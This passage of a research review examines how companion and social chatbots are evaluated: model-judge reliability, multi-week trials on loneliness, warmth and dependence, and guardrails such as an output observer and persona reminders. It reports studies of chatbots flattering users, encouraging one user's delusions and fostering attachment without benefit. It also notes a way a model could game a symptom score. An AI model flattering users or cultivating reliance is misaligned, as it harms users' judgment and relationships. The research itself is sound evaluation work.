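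*VERA-MH* (2026) tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk. The rater reads a complete simulated conversation, then answers a structured series of narrow questions about whether the chatbot handled the risk safely.

Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, proposes criteria that extend over many conversations. The aim is to establish whether a system remains the same conversational partner over time. Natangelo divides this into five requirements:

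- *Situated memory*: the system recalls important facts when they become relevant.
- *Goal persistence*: it keeps to its aims, such as accuracy, under social pressure.
- *Autonomous self-correction*: it notices its own errors, and its corrections last.
- *Stylistic and semantic stability*: it keeps a recognisable manner and doesn't change its position without saying so.
- *Persona and role continuity*: it keeps to its role and the limits of that role.

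For example, a user mentions a peanut allergy in the first session and asks for help planning meals in the fifth. The system should take the allergy into account without a reminder. If it suggests a recipe with peanuts, scoring each reply separately could miss the failure, because the recipe would be a good answer for anyone without the allergy.

Natangelo counts a system as having continuity only if it meets all five requirements, which is closer to taking the worst score than the mean. But the paper is a conceptual proposal, with no test procedure, pass mark or results. Natangelo argues that current designs can't meet the requirements however large the models become, and cites failures in deployed products as evidence. These cases don't show how often such failures happen, or whether a better model of the same design would avoid them. A tester could start by mentioning an allergy in the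 first session of a hundred separate trials, then counting how many times the system still takes it into account in the fifth session.

### How far to trust a model judge

Few testers can pay people to read thousands of long transcripts, so most of these scores come from model judges. The judges' reliability depends heavily on what they have to decide.

Model judges do well on narrow questions with clear definitions. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), two model judges answered closed questions about whole transcripts and matched the majority of five human experts 85% and 89% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 77% to 88% of the time. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) validated the *VERA-MH* test and found that agreement corrected for chance was 0.77 among clinicians and at least as high between clinicians and model judges. The judges were also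 very consistent when they rated the same conversation again.

An earlier version worked less well. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians rated a chatbot's behaviour as actively damaging 7% of the time, but the model judge never did. The developers credit the later improvement partly to narrower questions. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) also suggests that simpler questions help. All five human raters agreed on about a quarter of replies, and on those a model judge matched them 93% of the time with a yes-or-no label and 63% with a graded scale. Part of that difference is luck, since a guess is more likely to be right when there are only two options.

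Judges do much worse at telling how a conversation felt. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 1,636 conversations between strangers, who talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated the experience. The best judge's scores correlated at only 0.32 with the participants' ratings. Given two conversations that differed moderately in success, the best judge picked the better one 66% of the time, while picking the longer transcript was right 61% of the time.

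The researchers then tried telephone calls in which people booked or changed flights with either an AI or a human agent. Human raters agreed 84% of the time about which of two calls handled the task better. The best judge was right 65% of the time, no better than always picking the shorter call. Longer conversations therefore tended to be better in friendly chats but worse in bookings, so a judge that always preferred longer or shorter conversations would be wrong about one of the two kinds. All of these judges were small open models, and a leading model might do considerably better.

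Problems that span several turns are also hard to detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored a live food-ordering system. The judge caught faults visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, but missed those that required following the conversation, such as losing track of the customer's basket. In one batch, it found two of the nine kinds of problem that human reviewers had identified. In another, it flagged no turns, while people confirmed 23 defects. Its instructions covered only personalisation, the customer's intent and the brand's tone, so better instructions might have helped.

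Other studies found a milder version of this weakness. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), agreement with human raters was 0.70 for how natural a dialogue was and 0.51 for its overall coherence. In *ToolTurns* (2026), agreement was 0.68 for whether the model completed the task and 0.53 for the quality of the dialogue. Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because judges in *ObjexMT* (2025) were better at working out what a user wanted in longer transcripts.

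A judge with only moderate agreement can still be useful for comparing systems, because some of its errors cancel out over many conversations. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, when people rated one system clearly higher than another, the coherence judge ranked the two in the same order 84% of the time. Such a judge is reasonable for choosing between two companions, but not for deciding whether a particular resident's conversation went wrong.

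### Order, length and the choice of judge

When a judge compares two texts, their order biases the verdict. Two of the models in the study of conversations between strangers picked the first text about 90% of the time. Newer and larger models have the problem too. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on up to 56% of pairs when the order was swapped. Testers can show each pair in both orders and discard contradictory verdicts, but at that rate they would discard more than half.

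Model judges also tend to favour longer answers. When human raters in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) considered two responses equally good and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 69% of the time. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of spoken dialogue, human raters also showed a bias towards length, of 12.9% compared with 17.3% for model judges. In small talk, where wordiness is one of the main faults, this bias could reward the behaviour that the test is meant to detect.

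Some judges are far better than others. For *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of conversations in which one contained a single flaw in a single turn. Each of 21 judges had to name the worse conversation, the faulty turn and the type of flaw. The researchers rated the judges on the scale used for chess players. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 1,959, and the weakest judge scored 762. Those ratings imply that on a pair the weakest judge would get right 10% of the time, the best would be right 99% of the time. Four rewrites of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 did not bring it up to the level of its predecessor, so Tang and colleagues recommend changing the judge rather than adjusting the prompt.

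The ranking also depended on which model had written the conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote the original set and came second. When Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found no significant tendency for judges to favour models from their own family, but a judge unrelated to the model under test is still safer.

The three judges in *Hy-MultiTurn* ranked the tested models almost identically, yet their scores for the same model differed by up to 8.7 percentage points. A fixed pass mark therefore means little unless the tester also names the judge. To put different judges on one scale, Züfle and colleagues run each new judge on 32 conversations with known human ratings and then adjust its scores:

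$$c' = \mu_h + \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}(c - \mu_m),$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are those of the judge. This corrects a judge that is too lenient or bunches its scores together. It leaves the order of the conversations unchanged, so it can't help a judge that ranks them wrongly.

Judging errors affect some measures much more than others. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of good replies, independently of one another, the mean score barely changes. But the chance that a flawless conversation of fifty replies gets at least one false failure is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, which would badly distort a survival curve or any count of conversations with an unsafe reply. Missed failures distort the same measures in the other direction. For example, the food-ordering judge's verdicts would have produced perfect survival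 for the batch with 23 defects. Before relying on these measures, the tester needs people to reread a sample of the replies the judge failed, to find false alarms, and a sample of whole conversations it passed, to find missed failures.

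## What do studies that follow people for weeks add?

A care-home resident might chat with a robot every evening for a month and stop playing cards with her neighbours because the robot is easier company. A careful judge could read all thirty transcripts, find each conversation kind, coherent and safe, and have no way of knowing about the card games.

Studies that follow people for weeks can measure effects that a single transcript doesn't show. Loneliness, reliance and time spent with others are part of a person's life, which mostly happens outside the chat. Social skills also need to be measured there, since someone can become good at small talk with a robot and still freeze at a checkout. Other effects are spread across separate conversations. Asking a chatbot to check one awkward email is ordinary, but asking it about every email for two months is a form of reliance, and each transcript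 shows only one request. The study of disempowerment in Claude conversations was also limited because it couldn't measure users' later regrets.

To see such changes, researchers need a longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly over days, weeks or months.

### Choosing a comparison

If lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion app, a survey will find that its users are lonelier than other people, even if the app helps them a little. Randomly assigning people to different chatbots avoids this problem because the groups then differ at the start only by chance.

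Researchers still have to decide what the comparison group does, and that choice can change how beneficial a companion appears. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

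The groups also have to be large, because the effects are usually small. If $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, then a simple comparison needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. An effect of 0.2 requires about 400 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600. Measuring each person several times reduces these numbers somewhat, since good and bad days partly cancel out.

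Repeated measurement also shows whether an effect lasts after the novelty wears off. But the longer a study runs, the more people drop out, and those who drop out may be the ones the chatbot bored or upset.

### Does talking longer make people lonelier?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. It randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the person liked). Each week the participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic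 use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

The table shows the main differences at the end of the trial, adjusted for people's starting levels. The differences appear to be in points on each scale. A dash means the researchers reported no clear difference.

| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Contact with people (0–5) | Dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
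| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These differences are tiny. Loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77, so the 0.04 gap between neutral voice and text is about a twentieth of the typical spread between people.

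The last row attracted the most concern because it links longer use to worse scores on all four outcomes. But the study didn't assign people to talk longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. The data can't distinguish this from harm done by the chatbot.

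The comparison between voice and text has a less obvious version of the same problem. People with the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and the researchers adjusted for this difference. Six minutes a day is typical for voice but high for text, so the adjustment in effect compares typical voice users with text users who are keener than most. Because the assignment to voice or text itself changed how long people talked, adjusting for that time brings back some of the bias that random assignment had removed.

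The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 completed the study and met its rules, which excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row.

The trial also provides little evidence about very heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged, spent about 14 hours a day on it.

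### Wanting more and liking it less

Researchers can test the effect of a larger dose by assigning people different doses. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with a chatbot's warmth in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B that made its replies more relationship-seeking, with humour, simulated emotion, talk about itself and signs of personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this direction to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm.

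Then 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or government policy, with a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end.

At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. The warm versions were no more helpful than the cold ones at any stage.

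Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Psychologists distinguish liking from wanting because people with an addiction can want something without liking it. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by how sad people were that the week's conversations had ended. This sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions and grew over the month, even as people felt less understood. Compared with users of the cold versions, users of the warm ones also became about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

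Most of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the model, so it may reflect the ending rather than a steadily strengthening bond. Individual trends also showed that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Ratings fluctuate, so some people would show this pattern by chance. The difference between groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the warm version also discussed personal matters.

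Whatever people wanted, they did not measurably benefit. Emotional health did not differ between the warm and cold versions (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For loneliness and social ties, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations, which could be chance. These narrow intervals rule out all but very small average effects, though a few very isolated people could still have gained or lost a lot. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who argued about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

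Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose of warmth and fell at the highest dose. When the researchers scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the typical model released in 2025 was a little below that peak.

### Three weeks of being agreed with

An AI's agreement can also do harm outside the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans took part in a three-week trial. Three groups talked to GPT-4o four times a week about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The model affirmed whatever the first group thought, stayed neutral with the second and challenged the third. A fourth group had no AI conversations.

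The agreeable version did best during the conversations. People felt more understood, found it more helpful and felt better afterwards than with the neutral version. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the model remembered nothing between sessions. Any tester who collected ratings after each chat would have chosen this version.

Yet its users were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the agreeable chatbot would be the less satisfied about 56% of the time. They didn't see other people any less. Users of the neutral version felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points for users of the agreeable version. Users of the agreeable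 version were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to a friend.

The earlier finding was that one agreeable conversation makes people less willing to apologise. That harm concerned a particular dispute, and a friend could still change the person's mind. If the person starts to find friends less satisfying, that correction may become less likely. Ibrahim and colleagues did not observe this drop in correction, though, and three weeks may be too short to see it.

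Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the topics deliberately involved questionable decisions, where flattery matters most. The group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys, so the weekly results are mainly useful for comparing chatbot styles, not for judging whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

### What chatbot use replaces

Researchers can test whether people are better off without AI by paying them to stop using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for new messages.

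People who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended. Most had been using ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the topics in their chat histories concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had started asking family for recipes or colleagues for ideas. If that explains the result, the loneliness came from missed conversations with other people, and checking ChatGPT transcripts for bad replies would not reveal it.

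This explanation rests on a small effect from a trial with weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded the people most attached to it. In the one-day group 74% finished, compared with 86% in the two-week group, possibly because the two-week group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6.

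If more people drop out of one group than another, the groups can appear to differ even when the treatment had no effect. Imagine two groups of 100 people, each with half scoring 3 for loneliness and half scoring 2, so that both average 2.5. If 26 of the less lonely people leave one group, its average rises to 2.68, although nobody has become lonelier. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to allow for drop-out and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.

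Longer-term data show a similar pattern but can't establish the cause. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were then using chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But the second survey measured all three at once, so it can't show which changed first. For example, someone who has moved to a new town may see fewer people first and turn to a chatbot afterwards.

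In the abstention trial, the heaviest users gained no more from stopping than the others did. This counts against the idea that long hours with a chatbot make people lonely, because the heaviest users should then have gained most. People with older accounts did gain more, perhaps because they had lost the habit of asking anyone else.

These results are consistent with the trials in which a warmer or more flattering chatbot made little difference to people's social lives. Those trials mainly compared one kind of chatbot with another, while the abstention trial compared using AI with not using it. A guardrail that makes replies less flattering may therefore not reduce the time that AI use takes away from other people.

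Stopping might also have a different effect on someone who uses a chatbot for company. Software can be designed to encourage real-life activity and contact with others, as the app Flourish is. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial in which 486 American students either received Flourish or carried on with the support their colleges already offered. The review of AI companions reports better emotional and general well-being among Flourish users in what appears to be the same trial. Because the other students received no app, part of the benefit could come from having something new to do or from expecting it to help.

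### Robots in homes and a school

The researchers who claimed that people judge social goals subjectively, relationally and afterwards had put robots into settings with such goals. Ramnauth and colleagues describe two robots that ran without an operator, each with a component that checked the model's proposed replies.

The robot that helps autistic adults practise small talk was used in people's homes. Its developers reported in 2025 that, over a week, users enjoyed the practice and made progress in starting conversations and making eye contact. An observer can see those skills, so the result doesn't depend only on whether users liked the robot. But the training is meant to help them talk to people, and they may improve because they have got used to the robot. To test whether the skills carry over, researchers would have to watch each user with a stranger before and after the training, and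 again some weeks later.

A school used RESET, the robot for upset children, in its de-escalation room for a month. The robot is meant to get children back to class, so a long interaction is a bad sign.

A child can miss more class even when each visit gets shorter. Say a child used to visit the room twice a week for 20 minutes each time. With the robot there, each visit takes only 12 minutes, but the child comes four times a week and so misses 48 minutes of class instead of 40. Each visit looks like an improvement, so a tester has to follow the child for weeks to notice the problem. The tester also needs figures from before the robot arrived, or from a similar school without one, since children may settle down over a term anyway.

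Both deployments are weaker evidence of benefit than the large trials. A week is too short for the novelty of a robot in the living room to wear off, and a month in one room can't show how the robot would do in other schools. But the deployments show that such systems can operate among the people they are meant for, which tests with simulated users can't establish.

### Measuring use in the field

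The results of these studies are hard to compare because each had its own design and participants. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose shared infrastructure, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. In its "testing sandbox", large panels of people would use commercial AI systems remotely for set tasks and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned them. A "metrics hub" would turn these accounts into regularly published indicators of how useful a system is, how much friction it causes and how well it works across varied uses.

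FRAME is based on the idea that people differ greatly in how they phrase requests and what they do with the answers. It would measure this variety, which benchmarks treat as noise. Schwartz and Waters illustrate why this matters with another team's workplace study, in which generative AI was supposed to save time but made staff's work more intense and fragmented.

FRAME so far offers a design but no findings. It may also be better suited to studying office use than companionship, because a panel member told to chat with a companion for a study is in a different situation from a lonely person who chose to. The plan to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks is ethically right, but it leaves out the crises that matter most. The evaluations' sponsors would also need to have no say over which results are published. Schwartz and colleagues had earlier suggested a sensible division of labour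 in which adversarial testers find a failure and field tests then measure how often it happens in regular use.

### Models change faster than people can be studied

A four-week trial takes months to run and publish, so by the time a developer learns from it whether a model is good for people, the developer has usually replaced the model. Kirk and colleagues collected their data between April and June 2025 and published in December. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which was already more than a year old.

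One way to help these studies stay useful as models change is to study a property instead of a product. A trial of five levels of warmth in Llama 3.1 70B with British adults remains useful if testers can measure how warm a new model is and use the trial's results to estimate the likely effect. This works only if warmth means the same thing in a much more capable model, which might be better at remembering what matters to someone or at leaving them alone at the right times.

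Another answer is to use a proxy, a quick measurement that stands in for a slow one, as blood pressure does for the risk of a stroke. The obvious proxies have failed. Ratings after the first session overstated the lasting appeal of warm models. In ratings after each session, users preferred the flattering chatbot, but those who used it became less satisfied with other people.

Another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments offers a more promising candidate. After a single conversation with the flattering version, people expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt less need to talk the matter over with anyone. Both answers take a minute to collect and match the direction of the three-week result. The measure is worth investigating, but one agreement between a short and a long study isn't enough to rely on it.

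To validate a proxy, researchers need many pairs of short and long results. If $S_k$ is the effect of chatbot version $k$ on the quick measure and $L_k$ is its effect after several weeks, they can fit

$$L_k = a + bS_k + e_k$$

and see how small the errors $e_k$ are. The comparison has to be between versions and not between people. Cheerful people may rate every chatbot highly and also be less lonely, so that ratings predict loneliness very well from one person to the next. A developer who then raised the ratings by making the chatbot more charming would not make anyone less lonely. Kirk and colleagues' trial has 20 combinations of warmth, topic and memory, which would be a start, but they all use the same underlying model.

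Even a validated proxy can stop working, particularly once developers train their models to score well on it, so someone has to keep checking it against what happens to people. A standing panel of consenting users could answer a few questions each month about loneliness, time with others and reliance on the system, and share a log of when they used it. When a new model came out, a random half of the panel could receive it a month before the rest, which would make each release a controlled trial.

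The abstention study shows that much of this can be done. People installed the extension and answered short daily surveys, and 326 of the 442 who completed the final survey also shared records of their ChatGPT use. The records were useful because people who had given up AI for two weeks reported afterwards that they were still using it much less than the other group, but the records showed no clear difference.

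A panel of volunteers would be least informative about the people at greatest risk. Someone experiencing a delusion is unlikely to keep up with monthly surveys, and no ethics board should let researchers randomly assign a suicidal person to a model that might be worse. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, every participant could press a button to report harm and end the session, but people used it only for technical faults. That is reassuring about the trial, but it also suggests that ordinary samples rarely contain the conversations that guardrails most need to handle.

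## How well do guardrails that follow the whole conversation work?

Studies that follow people for weeks measure harm after it has happened. A guardrail has to act before the person reads the model's reply, and it has to use the earlier conversation to catch failures that build up over time. Developers have tried checking each proposed reply and blocking bad ones, reminding the model of its role as the conversation goes on, and giving it notes about earlier warning signs. Each method can probably change what a model writes, but there is little evidence yet that the person ends up better off.

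### How the Grounded Observer works

Ramnauth and colleagues described their design, the Grounded Observer, in May 2026. A base model writes each reply, and the design doesn't assume that the model will follow any rules. A separate component, the observer, checks each reply before the person sees it. The rules are part of the observer, so developers can add or change one without retraining the base model.

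The idea comes from robotics, where engineers often pair a learned controller with a safety system that overrides dangerous movements. In a conversation, the *safe set* $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$ contains every state that the developer considers acceptable. A conversation that starts in the safe set should never leave it. A reply $a$ is *admissible* if it keeps the conversation there whatever happens next:

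$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s_t) = \{a : f(s_t, a, \xi) \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every possible } \xi\}.$$

As before, $s_t$ is the current state, $f$ gives the next state, and $\xi$ is whatever the system doesn't control, mainly the person's next message.

Taken literally, this condition is too strict. A person can answer even the kindest message by saying that they want to die. If the safe set excludes conversations with someone in crisis, no reply is admissible. The working system therefore uses an approximation, $\mathcal{A}^{O}_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$, which contains the replies that the observer accepts. If $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the base model writes reply $a_t$, the restricted policy is

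$$\pi^{O}_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \propto \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{a_t \in \mathcal{A}^{O}_{\text{safe}}(s_t)\}.$$

The last factor is 1 for an accepted reply and 0 for a rejected one. The symbol $\propto$ means that the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1.

Suppose Alex asks his care-home robot about the weekend. The base model would offer him news articles with probability 0.6, recite the forecast with probability 0.3, and say it would like to sit by the river with probability 0.1. If the observer rejects only the offer of news, the probability of the forecast rises to 0.75 and that of the river to 0.25. If it rejects the forecast too, the robot always talks about the river. But filtering can't produce a reply that the base model would never write, so if the model never writes anything sociable, the observer would reject every reply.

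### Rules with tolerances

Before the observer applies its rules, software extracts measurable features from the conversation and the proposed reply, such as the reply's length or how often the model has repeated itself. Each rule, which the paper calls an overlay, compares some of these features with a limit and returns a score for the size of any breach. It can also add a short explanation. A setting called rigidity determines how large a breach the observer tolerates.

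In the paper's worked example, the rule requires some empathy whenever the person is frustrated. The software estimates the person's frustration at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is high enough to trigger the rule. The minimum empathy score is $\tau = 0.50$, and the proposed reply scores 0.21. The shortfall is

$$\delta = \tau - e(a_t) = 0.50 - 0.21 = 0.29,$$

where $e(a_t)$ is the reply's empathy score. The observer accepts the reply if $\delta$ is no larger than the tolerance $\epsilon$.

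| Empathy of the proposed reply | Shortfall | Tolerance of 0.05 | Tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.29 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 0.47 | 0.03 | Accepted, possibly with advice for later replies | Rejected |

When the observer rejects a reply, it sends the base model the rule that the reply broke and requests another. If several attempts fail, the system can use a safe response prepared in advance. It can also use this fallback when the observer's scores are uncertain or when two rules conflict.

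These decisions depend on accurate measurements. Suppose the empathy score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the tolerance is 0.01, so that a reply passes if it scores at least 0.49. The observer would then reject about 27% of replies whose true empathy is 0.55, which should pass, and accept about 18% of those whose true empathy is 0.40, which should fail. If the base model keeps writing replies with a true empathy of 0.40 and the errors are independent, the chance that one passes within four attempts is about 56%. Asking for rewrites until one passes can therefore let through a reply that the observer has misjudged.

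Rules can also use features from several turns. For a tutor, Ramnauth and colleagues propose keeping a running score $n_t$ of how negative its recent feedback has been, and calculating the margin

$$m_t = n_{\max} - n_t,$$

where $n_{\max}$ is the most negativity the developer will accept. As the margin narrows, the observer allows only gentler wording. Another proposal is *lookahead*, in which a model predicts how the person might respond to a reply and the observer rejects replies that often lead to trouble. Both are suggested extensions, and lookahead would depend on how well the model predicts real people.

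### The observer in small talk

The only detailed test results come from an early version in the 2024 small-talk paper. Ramnauth and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo both to write the replies and to act as the observer. Separate software measured each reply's length, tone, number of specific details, coherence, and similarity to words such as "help" and "information". For a small breach, the observer let the reply through and gave the model advice for the next one, such as using a lighter tone. For a large breach, it could require up to three rewrites. The decision to require them was partly random, to limit delays.

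This version made little use of the conversation's history. Most of its measurements covered a single reply, and the coherence measurement covered only that reply and the one before it. Its advice carried over to later replies, but the tests can't show how much tracking a whole conversation improves a guardrail.

In the first test, the three volunteers from the original study had 50 more text conversations with the observer running. The model wrote 250 replies. The observer gave mild corrections for 106 of them (42.4%) and forced rewrites of 14 (5.6%). Research assistants then rated the messages on the same four norms of small talk as before. On all four, the model's average rating was closer to the volunteers' average than plain ChatGPT-3.5's had been in the earlier conversations.

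Rewriting can explain only a small part of any improvement. Even if each of the 14 rewrites had moved a reply the full four points along the five-point scale, the average over 250 replies would have changed by only

$$\frac{14 \times 4}{250} \approx 0.22.$$

Any larger improvement on these scales must have come mainly from the advice that influenced later replies, so in practice the observer worked more like a series of specific reminders than the filter in the formula.

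The assistants rated brevity, tone, specificity and coherence, the qualities the observer was enforcing. Their ratings show that the system could make a model follow its rules, but not that following them made the conversation better, since a chatbot can be brief and still be dull to talk to.

The comparison also favoured the observer because the plain model had only its original one-sentence instruction. A longer prompt explaining the four norms, or a length limit, might have produced much of the same improvement without an observer.

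### People who met the robot and people who watched it

The researchers then put both versions into a small tabletop robot and had 25 people talk to it. Each person had three conversations with each version, in random order, and commented after each set. Twenty-one people complained about the plain version's replies, and one compared them to "speaking to a wall". Twenty-three described the observer version's replies with words like relevant, human-like or natural.

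These comments are the best evidence for the observer because they come from participants who experienced both versions. The study was small, though, and didn't report numerical ratings from participants. The researchers grouped the comments themselves in what they call an informal analysis. Participants commented soon after talking, so nobody knows which version they would have preferred after a month.

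Finally, 100 people recruited online watched videos of five of the participants, each shown once with each version. On ten-point scales, the viewers rated the observer version 1.5 points higher for naturalness, 1.8 for casualness and 1.0 for responsiveness. These qualities are less closely tied to the observer's rules, so this was a more independent test. But the viewers had not taken part in the conversations, and they all watched the same five pairs of videos, so one unusually good conversation would have raised every viewer's average.

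### Did the observer prevent drift?

In 2026, Ramnauth and colleagues wrote that the small-talk comparison showed that prompts were not enough to prevent gradual drift, while the observer stabilised the conversation over time. The published comparison doesn't establish this, because it used each conversation's average rather than the change from one reply to the next.

An average can improve a lot without any change in drift. Suppose wordiness rises from 4 to 5 over a conversation without the observer and from 2 to 3 with it. The observer lowers the average by two points, but the model still drifts by one point. In the original study, most of the failure was present from the first reply, so the average could improve a lot in this way. The researchers had ratings for all 250 replies in order and could have calculated the slopes, as they had for the plain models.

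The robots in homes and a school made more use of the conversation's history. The school's system was much closer to a guardrail that follows the whole conversation. Each activity had its own observer, and a higher-level observer controlled when the robot switched activities, stopped or stayed silent, based on signs such as a long silence, repeated refusals or a child's fixation on one subject.

But Ramnauth and colleagues concede that their three applications don't prove that the observer performs best or beats other methods in a controlled comparison. They call the applications "existence proofs", which is fair, since a design can work in a school for a month without being better than a simpler one.

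### Reminding a model of its role

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, a September 2026 experiment, measured change over time and had a proper control. It tested ways to keep a simulated student in character, so that developers can use such students to test teaching software. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms who was telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student.

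After every four messages, four model judges rated the latest stretch on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. The researchers ran 200 conversations in each of six conditions. One condition had no reminders. Two repeated the full description of the student, either on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved by about four points. Two more used a short reflective prompt to remember the persona, with the same two timings. In the sixth, another model wrote a targeted reminder of two to four sentences based on which symptoms had changed.

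| Reminder | First score | Last score | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Targeted, when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, when reminders could start to have an effect. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 19.9 points without reminders and by 7.7 points with targeted ones, which is about 61% less. Most of the 7.7-point drop came before the first reminder, so starting earlier might have helped.

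Sending reminders only when there were signs of drift had no clear overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. It typically took at least as many reminders, because the score moved so often. Monitoring seems to have been more useful for choosing the content of reminders than their timing. This also fits the small-talk test, where the observer told the model which norm it had broken.

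The benefit may be smaller than the 87% suggests, because the same 18 symptoms guided the reminders and determined the score. A model told to show more restlessness could mention fidgeting in every message and score well without sounding like a real student. No people rated the conversations, so nobody checked whether this happened.

The targeted reminders were also meant to restore the student's behaviour in the first four messages, whether or not that behaviour was good. A companion that lectured from the start would get reminders to keep lecturing. To help a companion, the target would have to be a description of good behaviour instead.

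### Notes about earlier warning signs

OpenAI's safety summaries deal with risks that become clear only when two conversations are read together. For example, a user might say on Monday that they want to hurt someone, then on Thursday ask an ordinary question about that person's routine. A model given only Thursday's conversation would have no evidence of the risk.

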